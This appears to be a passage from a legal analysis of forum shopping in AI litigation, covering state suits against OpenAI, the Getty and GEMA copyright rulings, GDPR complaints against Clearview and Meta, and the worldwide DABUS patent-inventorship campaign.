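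The state's lawyers had prepared for OpenAI's removal of the case to federal court. A state can sue under COPPA only in federal court, so they had stated in the complaint that Florida was making no federal claim. On 10 July they asked for a remand and for OpenAI to pay their legal fees, arguing that it had no reasonable basis for the removal. They also pointed out that COPPA was only one of several theories behind the consumer claims, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Others concerned what OpenAI had told the public about testing and reliability.

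Federal courts have a test for state claims that contain a federal question, which the law firm Duane Morris' *New York State Court of Mind* (2025) sets out in an account of New York's suit against the insurer Allstate over a data breach. Such a claim belongs in federal court only if:

1. the claim cannot succeed without an answer to the federal question;
2. the parties actually dispute that question;
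3. the question is substantial, meaning important to the federal system as a whole and not merely to the parties;
4. a federal court can take the case without upsetting the division of work between federal and state courts.

New York's case failed the test and went back to state court. Florida addressed the first condition by arguing that it could win on other theories, and OpenAI addressed the second and third with its argument about novelty.

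Judge Cannon remanded the Florida case in September. According to Mealey's in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), she held that she had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on the violation of a federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply. A defendant can normally argue preemption in whichever court hears the case. Complete preemption applies only where Congress has taken over a field so thoroughly that even a claim written under state law counts as federal. The Supreme Court has found it in only a handful of statutes, such as the one on employee benefit plans. Cannon's ruling is in line with *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), in which the Supreme Court refused federal jurisdiction over a state negligence claim that relied on a breach of federal drug-labelling rules.

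Federal law does not allow an appeal against a remand of this kind, so no higher court will review Cannon's reasoning. Another federal judge could disagree with it if OpenAI removed a different state's case to federal court. The transfer still delayed the Florida case by about ten weeks. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that on 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the Highlands County court to halt OpenAI's development work. He could hardly have pressed that request while the two sides were arguing over which court had the case.

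A year earlier, Florida had also failed to get a case sent back to state court. It had sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, under a new state law that keeps children off some social media, and a federal judge refused to return the case. Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025) reports that he separately denied Florida an injunction because he thought the law was probably unconstitutional. Florida asked the federal appeals court to undo the rulings and argued again that the case belonged in state court, according to Minsky's *Fla. Urges 11th Circ. To Remand Snap Inc. Suit To State Court* (2025). The same judge had already blocked parts of the law in another case, so Florida had good reason to want a different court.

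State courts do not always favour the plaintiff, though. Law360's *OpenAI Ducks Fees As Ga. Defamation Suit Is Remanded* reports that a federal judge also sent Mark Walters's defamation suit against OpenAI back to state court in Georgia. OpenAI later won the case there.

### Why eight states filed eight suits

The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 could have filed one federal complaint. In 2023, 33 states did that against Meta, and their case went to a federal judge in California who was already handling hundreds of private suits over social media. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thinks the eight want to try their cases before local juries, and adds in *A view from DC* that each complaint follows its own state's consumer statute. A federal judge would have to learn all eight laws and could only predict how each state's highest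 court would read its own.

New Mexico kept its separate suit against Meta in its own courts, won a $375 million penalty from a jury, and in August 2026 obtained an order for another $567 million to repair the harm, according to Tom's Hardware.

The attorneys general also chose among counties. Bernard and Hendrix list the eight courts, five of which are in the county that contains the state capital. Arkansas, Nebraska and West Virginia filed in Faulkner, Buffalo and Mason counties. Florida filed in Highlands, a rural county far from Tallahassee and Miami. To file there, the Florida Attorney General needed only to allege that the violations affected more than one of the state's court districts, including the one that covers Highlands County. For a chatbot with users all over Florida, the same allegation would be true of any county.

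Nine state courts, including Florida's, will now consider much the same claims at about the same time. None of these courts has to follow another, and each state has its own statute, so the attorneys general have a good chance of winning at least once and a poor chance of winning everywhere. Settlement is also harder for OpenAI than it would be with a single joint complaint, because any of the nine states can hold out. However, separate suits duplicate work, including repeated questioning of the same witnesses, and there is a real possibility that OpenAI will have to obey conflicting orders about one product.

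### One judge for the California cases

The seven private plaintiffs who sued over ChatGPT in November 2025 filed in two California counties, Los Angeles and San Francisco, and others later sued in Alameda and San Diego. California allows one judge to take over related cases from different counties if they share an important question of fact or law. The judge who decides whether to combine them also considers the convenience of the witnesses, how far each case has advanced, the risk of inconsistent rulings and the likelihood of settlement. Lawyers for the seven plaintiffs asked for their cases to be combined, arguing that all the claims concerned the same version of the product, GPT-4o, and that there were few appeal rulings on chatbot harms to guide several judges at once.

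OpenAI supported the request. The parents of Adam Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law had helped Edelson file the Raine case but had since left it, so the oldest suit and the seven newer ones had different lawyers. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) and combined 12 cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. He recommended San Francisco and suspended all 12 cases until a judge took charge. The suspension probably explains some of the opposition, because the Raines had the oldest case and the most to lose from a pause.

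The coordination judge manages the exchange of evidence and decides legal questions common to all the cases, but can separate a case with unusual facts, and the cases can be tried separately. For a test-case campaign, coordination mainly affects appeals. Murphy named a single appeal court, the First Appellate District in San Francisco, to review the proceeding. A published decision of any California appeal court binds trial courts throughout the state unless another appeal court disagrees, so one appeal over whether ChatGPT is a product could decide the question, for or against the plaintiffs, in every case in the group and in later suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers gave up the protection of having several independent judges in return for lower costs and a quicker route to binding precedent.

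The system covers only California's state courts. The estate of the son in the murder-suicide sued OpenAI separately in federal court. OpenAI argued that the federal suit should not go ahead alongside the state suit over the same deaths, but Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. State and federal courts in the same city may therefore decide the same question about the same conversations.

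### Federal divisions with one judge

Most federal courts assign cases at random, so a plaintiff who files in a court with many judges doesn't know who will hear the case. But these courts also split their territory into divisions, and some divisions have only one judge, so a plaintiff who files there is in effect choosing the judge.

Some litigants choose a court because they expect a particular judge to hear the case. By 2021 nearly a quarter of new US patent suits were going to Judge Alan Albright in Waco, Texas, who had openly invited them. His district began to spread Waco's patent cases among a dozen judges in 2022. That same year, a group of doctors opposed to abortion challenged the abortion drug mifepristone in Amarillo, Texas, where Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk heard nearly all civil cases. He suspended the drug's approval nationwide in April 2023. The Supreme Court stopped his order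 from taking effect and in 2024 unanimously threw the case out because the doctors had not shown that the approval harmed them.

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, recommended that judges be assigned at random, across the whole district, to any suit that seeks to block a state or federal policy statewide or nationwide. The recommendation is not binding, and the district that includes Amarillo declined to follow it. Defenders of the existing system say that people in remote towns deserve a judge nearby, and that critics object to the practice mainly when the other side uses it. The second argument has some merit, since opponents of Republican administrations tend to sue in Boston or San Francisco, where they cannot pick the judge but can be fairly confident of getting a sympathetic one. The choice of court has mattered somewhat less since June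 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect people who are not parties to the case, though plaintiffs can still seek relief for others through a class action.

The practice has already reached AI companies. In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI under competition law in Fort Worth, Texas, where two active judges hear most cases and neither defendant has its headquarters. Judge Mark Pittman drily suggested that the parties consider moving their headquarters to Fort Worth, but he kept the case because neither defendant had asked him to transfer it.

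The choice of state court can also affect which federal judge hears a case, because a removed case goes to the federal division that covers the county where it began. Highlands County belongs to Fort Pierce, a small division where Judge Cannon, whom President Trump appointed, is based. When Uthmeier's office chose the county, it could therefore make a good guess at who would hear the case if OpenAI removed it. Whether that influenced the choice is unknown, and any judge could have relied on the reasons she gave for the remand.

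### A London ruling and a Munich ruling on copies inside a model

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on, and reached different conclusions.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. It originally claimed that Stability had infringed its copyright by training the model on its photographs. UK copyright law covers acts done in the UK, and Getty had no evidence that the training took place there, so it dropped this claim during the trial in June 2025, more than two years after the case began. The High Court therefore never ruled on whether the training infringed copyright, which was the question that had attracted the most attention.

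Getty kept a second argument, based on a different part of the statute. It is unlawful to import an "infringing copy" into the UK, and an article can be one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the finished model was an infringing copy, wherever Stability had trained it. On 4 November Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an article need not be a physical object. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, had never stored Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about pictures that reproduced its watermark. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the infringing copy question.

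GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, chose a narrower case. It sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", which ChatGPT would reproduce in response to simple prompts. GEMA's claims concerned the copies it said remained inside the model and the lyrics the chatbot gave users, so the place of training mattered much less. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour. The court held that the model had "memorised" the lyrics, meaning it could return them almost unchanged, and that this was a reproduction even though the model held them only as probabilities spread over its parameters. European law lets developers copy works to analyse them for patterns, but in the court's view keeping the lyrics went beyond analysis. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for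 the output. The judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed.

Different laws partly explain the different rulings. English judges had to interpret a provision about imported articles, while German judges applied the right of reproduction, which EU law defines as covering copies "in any form". The evidence also differed. Getty did not try to show that the model had memorised its photographs, whereas the Munich court had evidence of nine songs reproduced nearly word for word. A London judge with GEMA's evidence might well have found copies in the model. The two cases are therefore more useful as a lesson for plaintiffs than as a demonstration of how far courts differ. GEMA chose a jurisdiction where its claim didn't depend on where the model was trained, and it chose works that it could make the model repeat.

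The rulings will also affect other countries in different ways. If a German court is unsure about the EU rules, it can refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, whose answer binds courts in all 27 member states. A Hungarian court made such a referral in 2025, in a dispute between a publisher and Google over its chatbot. Courts in London have been outside that system since Brexit and can treat such an answer only as persuasive.

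Filing in the wrong court can delay even a strong claim by years. Getty also sued Stability in the United States, where the training had taken place. It filed in Delaware in 2023, spent much of the next two years arguing with Stability over whether the court had jurisdiction over the company, then dropped the case and refiled in San Francisco in August 2025.

### Complaints to European regulators

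Data protection campaigners in Europe can complain to a regulator, at almost no cost, instead of going to court. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can complain to the regulator in the country where they live or work, or where the violation took place. The regulator must investigate, and it can order a company to stop using data or fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

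When a company operates in several countries, the GDPR gives the lead role to the data protection authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment. For Meta, Google and several other technology companies, that country is Ireland. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the national authorities, decides by a vote. In urgent cases, any authority can impose measures in its own territory for up to three months. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national regulator can act against it separately.

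Complaints filed in many countries can therefore have different effects. Those against a company established in Ireland all end up at the Irish Data Protection Commission, much like the nine courts that always rule alike in the earlier example. Filing widely is still useful because an authority that receives a complaint gains the right to object to the Irish draft decision. The Austrian privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, used this successfully. It complained in 2018 that Meta was wrongly relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for personalised advertising. The Irish commission proposed to accept Meta's argument, the other authorities objected, and the Board overruled the Irish commission, which then fined Meta €390 million.

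### Clearview AI: five complaints and no payments

Clearview AI, an American company, had collected billions of photographs of faces from the web and built a search engine that identifies people from a picture. It sold the service mainly to police forces. In May 2021 noyb, Privacy International and two other groups complained about Clearview to the regulators in Austria, France, Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. The company had no European establishment, so each regulator decided for itself.

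| Country | Decision | Paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million fine, early 2022 | No |
| United Kingdom | £7.55 million fine, May 2022 | No, Clearview appealed |
| Greece | €20 million fine, July 2022 | No |
| France | €20 million fine, October 2022, and another €5.2 million in 2023 for disobeying the order | No |
| Austria | No fine, but an order in 2023 to delete the complainant's data | Not applicable |

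All five regulators found against Clearview, but the company ignored most of the decisions. It argued that European law did not apply to it, and it had no European offices or bank accounts that authorities could easily seize. American courts do not ordinarily enforce another government's fines. Clearview did appeal in Britain, where a tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because it found that the regulator had no power over a company serving foreign police forces. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back. The same month, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, hoping that the threat of prosecution would sway executives who travel more than fines had swayed the company.

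American plaintiffs got further because Clearview was within reach of their courts. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it in an Illinois state court under the state's biometric privacy law, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies nationwide access to its database. Another Illinois suit shows how plaintiffs word their complaints to stay in state court. Federal courts require a concrete injury, so Melissa Thornley and her fellow plaintiffs alleged only that Clearview had broken the statute, not that this had hurt them. Clearview moved the case to federal court, but in 2021 a federal appeals court agreed that it had to go back.

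European regulators can at least reach Clearview's customers. In 2021, Sweden's regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor for using the service. The fines against Clearview itself established what the law requires but changed little about what the company did.

### Meta's AI training: eleven complaints and one regulator

In spring 2024 Meta told its European users that from 26 June it would train AI on their public posts and photographs, some of them many years old. It did not ask for consent, relying instead on a GDPR provision that permits the use of personal data for a "legitimate interest" unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh it. Users could object by filling in a form. On 6 June noyb complained to the authorities of 11 countries: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain. It asked them to use the urgency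 procedure, which would have let them act without waiting for Ireland.

The request was realistic. In July 2023 Norway's regulator had used the procedure to ban Meta's personalised advertising there, with a fine of a million kroner for each day Meta disobeyed, and the Board later extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area. On 14 June 2024, before any authority had imposed a ban this time, the Irish commission announced that Meta had agreed to pause its plans. The commission had not publicly objected before, so the complaints probably contributed a good deal to the change, though several national regulators had also been pressing the commission.

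In September 2024 the Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models in general, which the Board adopted that December. The Board declined to rule out legitimate interest as a basis for training and set out a three-step test. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, the use of personal data must be necessary for it, and people's rights, including their reasonable expectations about how their data would be used, must not outweigh it. The Board added that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so the GDPR may still apply to the finished model. Campaigners had wanted a rule that training needs consent. The Board instead left authorities to judge each case, which favoured whichever authority led the case.

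Meta announced in April 2025 that it would start training on 27 May, with a simpler objection form and notices to users. The Irish commission let it proceed after these changes. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, then asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency injunction, which the court refused on 23 May. It found that Meta's interest was legitimate, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that users could avoid the training by objecting or by making their posts private. The data was already public in the sense that search engines could find it. The judges relied partly on the Board's opinion and on the Irish commission's assessment. They also provisionally rejected an argument under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms combine data from different services.

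The Cologne ruling came in emergency proceedings and could not be appealed further, so it is weaker authority than its fame suggests. It was still influential. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who had been considering urgent measures, dropped them a few days later. In August another German appeal court, in Schleswig, rejected a Dutch foundation's request for an injunction because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to be urgent. Meta has been training on European users' public posts since 27 May 2025, and none of the 11 authorities is known to have upheld noyb's complaint. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that legitimate interest can justify AI training, which would take the question away from regulators and courts.

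The campaign delayed Meta by 11 months and got users a better way to object, but it did not get the rule it wanted. Independent forums would have given it a better chance of at least one ban. The one court to examine the merits relied on the lead regulator's view, which suggests that going to court at the last moment was a poor substitute for independent forums.

### Is forum shopping a problem?

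The usual complaint about forum shopping is that the choice of court should not decide a case. Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg's *Exorcising the Evil of Forum-Shopping* (1995) found that plaintiffs won 58 per cent of federal civil cases overall, but only 29 per cent of those that a judge had transferred out of the plaintiff's chosen court. Some of the gap must come from the cases themselves, since weak cases may be more likely to be transferred, but an effect remained after adjusting for such differences. If this is right, the choice of forum has a large effect on a plaintiff's chance of winning.

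A second objection is that judges may be less willing to follow a ruling when they know the plaintiff picked a sympathetic court. This matters more for test cases than for ordinary ones, because a campaign needs other courts to follow its victories. The mifepristone ruling made headlines around the world but left no usable precedent. Plaintiffs who gather in a convenient forum can also skew the law, because the courts that attract the most cases write the most opinions.

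Pamela Bookman, a law professor, defended the practice in *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping* (2016). She argued that it can give people a hearing they would not get at home, help enforce rules against companies that operate across borders, and push legal systems to improve. People who could not realistically sue a Californian company in their own country may be able to sue it in San Francisco, as the families from Tumbler Ridge are trying to do.

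Defendants choose forums too, which weakens the moral case against plaintiffs who do the same. OpenAI tried to get a different court by removing the Florida case. A company that puts its European headquarters in Dublin chooses its lead regulator years before anyone complains, and a developer that trains its models in the United States largely avoids British copyright law on training, as Getty found.

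The effect of choosing a forum depends largely on whether a single higher court will eventually answer the question. Where one will, as with fair use in the United States, the choice mostly affects who wins the first round and how long the litigation lasts. State consumer laws and the copyright laws of separate countries have no common court above them, so the first choice can permanently determine the outcome. Randomly assigning judges would prevent the worst abuses where a common higher court exists, with few drawbacks, but it would not help where there is none. The only remedies there are common legislation or a treaty, and companies might dislike the resulting rules more than they dislike forum shopping.

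## One patent question put to eighteen jurisdictions

Patent law, like copyright, has no common court above the national ones, so anyone seeking a single answer has to ask country by country. Ryan Abbott and Stephen Thaler have done this more thoroughly than any other litigants on an AI question. Abbott, a physician and law professor at the University of Surrey in England, had argued for years that patent law should reward inventions made by machines. Thaler, who runs a small AI company in Missouri, had built a machine called DABUS ("device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience") that he believed could invent.

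The Federal Court of Australia's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), relying on Thaler's account, describes DABUS as many small neural networks, each trained on one concept, such as money. Random disturbances connect the networks into chains, and the system looks for chains it has not formed before. Some networks, known as hot buttons, represent important outcomes such as pleasure. When a new chain includes a hot button, the disturbances stop and the system stores the chain as a memory. Thaler first fed DABUS basic concepts, then approved or rejected the ideas it offered, and finally let it run by itself.

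Thaler says the machine came up with two inventions. One is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal pattern of pits and bulges, which lets containers lock together and makes them easier to grip and quicker to heat or cool. The other is an emergency light that flickers in an irregular pattern, about four times a second, to attract attention.

### How the question reached 18 patent offices

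The campaign started in Britain because of the order in which the British office examines applications. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, the group's own account of its cases, explains that the office can assess whether an invention is new, inventive and useful before it deals with formalities such as the inventor's name. Thaler applied for a patent on the container on 17 October 2018 and on the light three weeks later, and filed matching applications at the European Patent Office (EPO). The British forms stated that he was not the inventor. He named DABUS as the inventor in July 2019, after both inventions had passed the preliminary assessment. The British office could then hardly avoid the question by finding that the machine had produced nothing worth patenting.

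An applicant normally has 12 months to file abroad and keep the date of the first application. On 17 September 2019 Thaler combined both inventions in one application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty. An application under the treaty reserves a place in the member countries, but there is no international patent, so each national office then decides under its own law. For a test case, this is a cheap way to put one question to many forums.

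The Project says that the filings in all 18 jurisdictions came from this single application. That is slightly simplified, because Thaler also filed directly in some places, including Germany, on the last day of the 12-month priority period, and Taiwan is outside the Patent Cooperation Treaty. Still, every office received essentially the same facts, and the only unusual feature was the inventor. The different results therefore mostly reflect differences in law and procedure.

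### The argument, premise by premise

Thaler's claim to a patent depends on three premises, and he needs all of them:

1. A machine can devise an invention without any human being the inventor.
2. Patent statutes do not restrict the word "inventor" to humans.
3. The owner of the machine owns what it invents.

Almost every court assumed for the sake of argument that DABUS had invented something. Patent offices do not investigate who really invented what, and in Australia the parties agreed that Thaler was not the inventor. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin, writing for a unanimous five-judge court, pointed out that nobody had investigated whether DABUS created the inventions.

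Some judges doubted that DABUS had worked without human help. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, stated in *DABUS* (2024) that no system known to science searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. Even Justice Jonathan Beach, the Australian judge who ruled for Thaler, considered DABUS only semi-autonomous. Beach described training in which a person approved or rejected the machine's ideas, which suggests that Thaler may have conceded too much when he said he was not the inventor.

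The dispute over the word "inventor" produced most of the case law. Beach treated it as an agent noun, a word for whoever or whatever performs an action. "Computer" once meant a person who computes and is now used for machines. He found nothing in the Australian statute that excluded a machine. He thought the patent office had confused the question of who can own a patent, which must be a person, with the question of who can invent.

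Most other courts thought these questions could not be separated, because patent law gives the right to a patent to the inventor first and to everyone else through the inventor. A machine cannot hold a right or pass one on. The US Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the federal appeals court for patent cases found the word unambiguous. *AI Inventorship and the Emerging Global Consensus* (2026), a survey by the American law firm Brooks Kushman, quotes the court's remark that it had no need to "ponder these metaphysical matters". The British statute defines the inventor as the "actual deviser", and the UK Supreme Court held that this could only be a human being.

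Of the courts that ruled against Thaler, the New Zealand High Court came closest to accepting the linguistic argument. It thought the statute's wording broad enough to make the argument possible, but found no sign that Parliament had meant to allow machines as inventors. In January 2025, Japan's Intellectual Property High Court found that the Japanese legislature had not foreseen autonomous inventions by AI. It left any change to the legislature because the effects on industry would need debate.

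Thaler relied on accession, an old rule of property law, to claim that the owner of a machine owns its inventions. Under this rule, the owner of a fruit tree owns the fruit, and "the farmer owns the cow and the calf", as his lawyers put it in the British case. Beach accepted the comparison. He added that Thaler must have some right to an invention made by DABUS, because if somebody stole it and patented it, Thaler could demand the patent from the thief.

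The British judges rejected the analogy. Conventus Law, a legal news service, reports that Lord Kitchin thought the argument failed because it did not remove the need for a human inventor. In any case, the rule applies only to physical things. This limit makes sense because only one person can have a calf, whereas any number of people can use an idea at once, and the law has to decide whether anyone should be able to stop them. The Indian patent office also held that owning DABUS's hardware and code did not entitle Thaler to a patent on its output.

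The Project also argues on policy grounds that patents on machine-made inventions would encourage people to build inventive machines and to publish results they might otherwise keep secret, and that naming the machine stops humans from taking credit for work they did not do. Beach was impressed by this argument and devoted a long passage to AI in drug research. The judges who ruled against Thaler mostly said the policy was a matter for legislators, without calling it wrong.

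### Two wins in the summer of 2021

In July 2021, South Africa's patent office issued the first patent anywhere to list DABUS as the inventor, with Thaler as the owner. The office checks only whether an application meets the formal requirements, not whether the invention is new or inventive. The Project points out that naming the inventor is a formal requirement, so the office must at least have let the entry pass. *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), a post on the blog The IPKat, calls the excitement about the grant overblown, because the office does not examine claims about inventorship in such applications. This seems right, since the office gave no reasons that another authority could adopt or reject.

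Justice Beach's ruling, on 30 July 2021, was much more valuable to the campaign because it was a reasoned judgment from a respected court. But on 13 April 2022, in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), five judges of the same court, the Federal Court of Australia, unanimously reversed it. They traced the law back to the English Statute of Monopolies of 1624, which allowed patents for the "true and first inventor", and concluded that a patent rewards human ingenuity. Section 15 of the modern Australian statute allows a patent to go to the inventor or to people who obtain the right in various ways. Beach had read these as independent alternatives, so Thaler could qualify under one of them even though DABUS could not qualify for a patent as the inventor. The five judges read every alternative as depending on a human inventor.

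The appeal judges also thought that Beach had been influenced by a mistaken fear that no invention made by an AI system could ever receive a patent if DABUS was not the inventor. They replied that nobody had examined whether the container had a human inventor. The parties had agreed that Thaler was not one, but who counts as an inventor is a question of law, which the parties cannot settle by agreement. The High Court of Australia, the country's top court, refused in November 2022 to hear a further appeal. The legal blog post *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (IPwars, 2023) contrasts the Australian High Court's approach with that of the UK Supreme Court, which thought it proper to take Thaler's statements at face value.

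### Why Germany and Switzerland count as both wins and losses

In Germany, Thaler offered the courts four ways to fill in the inventor's name, in order of preference:

1. DABUS, care of Stephen Thaler.
2. Nobody, because no inventor needs to be named.
3. Thaler, with a sentence in the description saying that an AI called DABUS created the invention.
4. Thaler, "which prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention", in the English translation that the Project published.

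On 11 June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice rejected the first three versions and accepted the last. It held that only a human can be an inventor, but that an applicant can and must name a human even if AI did most of the work. A human contribution is enough if it "significantly influenced the overall success", and it need not itself be inventive. The sentence in the third version cast doubt on whether Thaler was the inventor. The fourth version made clear that he had used DABUS as a means, and the remark about prompting had no legal effect.

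The German court expressly left open whether owning or building the system is enough to make someone the inventor, or whether the person must do something closer to the invention, such as choosing the training data, starting the search or selecting among the results. The Project's summary, that in Germany a human inventor "need only cause an invention to be made", therefore goes further than the judgment. The court also said that the patent office cannot check whether Thaler's legal assessment of his role is correct. Another person who claims to be the true inventor could still challenge him.

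The Swiss Federal Administrative Court went further on 26 June 2025. The Swiss patent office had argued that owning an AI system is not a sufficient contribution. According to the law firm Lenz & Staehelin, the court found Thaler's contribution sufficient because he had trained DABUS, provided its data, received its output and recognised it as a technical solution. Because the court refused his main request to register DABUS as the inventor, its press release is headlined *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025). The patent office did not appeal.

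The Project lists both countries with South Africa, under issued patents and successful appeals. Brooks Kushman lists both among 15 jurisdictions that exclude AI as an inventor. Both lists are accurate, because Brooks Kushman asks whether a patent can name a machine as its inventor, while the Project also cares whether the owner of an inventive machine can get a patent without hiding what the machine did. The Project won on that second point. The patent attorney Malte Köllner took a similar view of the German ruling, telling JUVE Patent that a person who gives an AI system a suitable problem can be named as the inventor of its solution.

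The Project won in Germany and Switzerland by naming a human, however, which it had argued would be unfair to other inventors because the human would get credit for work that the machine did. Both courts sent the application back for further examination instead of granting a patent. Germany did register a utility model in 2022, a short-term right that its patent office grants without checking that the invention is new.

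### The European appeal

The EPO handles applications for most European countries, separately from their national offices. Its appeal board ruled in December 2021 that a machine cannot be an inventor, but remarked that it knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of a device from naming himself as the inventor. In response, Thaler filed a divisional application, which is split off from an earlier one and keeps its date. He named himself as the inventor and attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention independently and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria".

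A different board of the European Patent Office refused this application on 5 February 2026 in *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026). The board accepted that inventions made with AI can receive patents and that the applicant can name a person who made a causal contribution. But Thaler's form and statement contradicted each other, so the office could not tell whom he was naming. Thaler then relied on the exact German words that the Federal Court of Justice had accepted, but these failed too, partly because the German and European forms differ. The German form is also meant for applicants who are themselves the inventor, and Thaler had confirmed on it that he was. The European form he used is meant for applicants who are not the sole inventor, so the same words left it unclear whether he meant to name the machine as well.

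Thaler could probably have avoided this result. During the earlier examination, the chairman twice invited him to file another version, and he refused. In January 2026, three weeks before the appeal hearing, he submitted a form with only his name. The board said this appeared to solve the problem but came too late.

### Outcomes by jurisdiction

India was one of the last countries to decide. On 15 April 2026 its patent office refused the application because DABUS has no legal status that would let it hold rights or make the declarations the statute requires. Unlike the British examiners, the Indian office also thought the container obvious in light of what was already known, according to *India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026) from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk. This could make Thaler's appeal harder to win, whatever the Delhi High Court decides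 about AI inventorship. The Indian patent firm Intepat reports in *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India's DABUS Position* (2026) that the court had not yet considered the merits at the end of July.

Thaler is also still pursuing his original claim in Canada. GreyB's *Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI as an Inventor on a Patent* (2025) reports that he wants the Federal Court to declare that DABUS qualifies as an inventor and that he owns its inventions.

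The table below gives the status of all 18 applications. The pending cases are as the Project listed them on 6 March 2026, except for the Indian entry.

| Jurisdiction | Main decisions | Position |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent issued, July 2021 | Granted with DABUS as inventor, without substantive examination |
| Germany | Federal Court of Justice, 11 June 2024 | DABUS refused, Thaler accepted; back with the patent office |
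| Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court, 26 June 2025 | DABUS refused, Thaler accepted; back with the patent office |
| Australia | Won 30 July 2021, reversed 13 April 2022 | Refused, final |
| United States | Federal Circuit, 5 August 2022; Supreme Court declined to hear the case, 24 April 2023 | Refused, final |
| United Kingdom | Supreme Court, 20 December 2023; High Court, 1 September 2025 | Refused twice, final |
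| European Patent Office | Appeal boards, 21 December 2021 and 5 February 2026 | Refused twice, final |
| Japan | Intellectual Property High Court, 30 January 2025 | Refused, final |
| Taiwan | Court ruling, August 2021, later upheld | Refused, final |
| Israel | Decided by March 2026 | Refused, final |
| Saudi Arabia | Accepted at first, then refused, by March 2026 | Refused, final |
| New Zealand | High Court, 17 March 2023 | Refused; permission to appeal granted |
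| South Korea | Seoul courts, 30 June 2023 and 16 May 2024 | Refused; appeal pending |
| China | Patent office; case filed in Beijing's Intellectual Property Court, 2024 | Refused; appeal pending |
| Canada | Commissioner of Patents, 5 June 2025 | Refused; appeal pending |
| Brazil | Patent office, by March 2026 | Refused; appeal pending |
| India | Patent office, 15 April 2026 | Refused; appeal pending in July 2026 |
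| Singapore | None | Awaiting examination |

Of the 18 applications, eight have ended in a final refusal and another six are under appeal after a refusal. No court judgment accepting a machine as an inventor is still in force.

### The cost of saying that no human invented anything

Two days after losing in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler filed a new British form for a divisional application, naming himself as the inventor. He included the same kind of statement that later failed at the EPO. He explained that the Supreme Court had changed his understanding of the law but not his view of the facts.

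In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), Michael Tappin, sitting as a deputy judge of the High Court of Justice, dismissed Thaler's appeal. The Supreme Court had confirmed that a machine cannot be an inventor, but it had not changed what makes a human an inventor. A patent office normally accepts an applicant's statement of who the inventor is, but it can reject one that is "obviously defective", and Thaler had identified DABUS in his own documents as the deviser of the inventions. Tappin also held that the new application had come too late to keep the original filing date. That alone would probably have defeated the application, because Thaler's earlier application was already public and the inventions were no longer new. The Court of Appeal declined to hear the case.

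During the Supreme Court hearing, Lord Kitchin asked the patent office's lawyer what would have happened if Thaler had named himself as the inventor at the start. The lawyer answered that there would have been no objection. In the judgment, Lord Kitchin noted that Thaler had never claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool", and that the outcome "might well have been different" if he had.

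If Thaler had named a human inventor, there would have been no test case, because a patent office that accepts a human name without checking it never has to decide whether a machine can be an inventor. To get a ruling, he had to insist that no human had invented anything, which gave the courts an unusually clear question. His insistence also limited the harm to others when he lost. The judges ruled only on an invention with no human inventor, so their decisions do not prevent researchers who use AI as a tool from getting patents.

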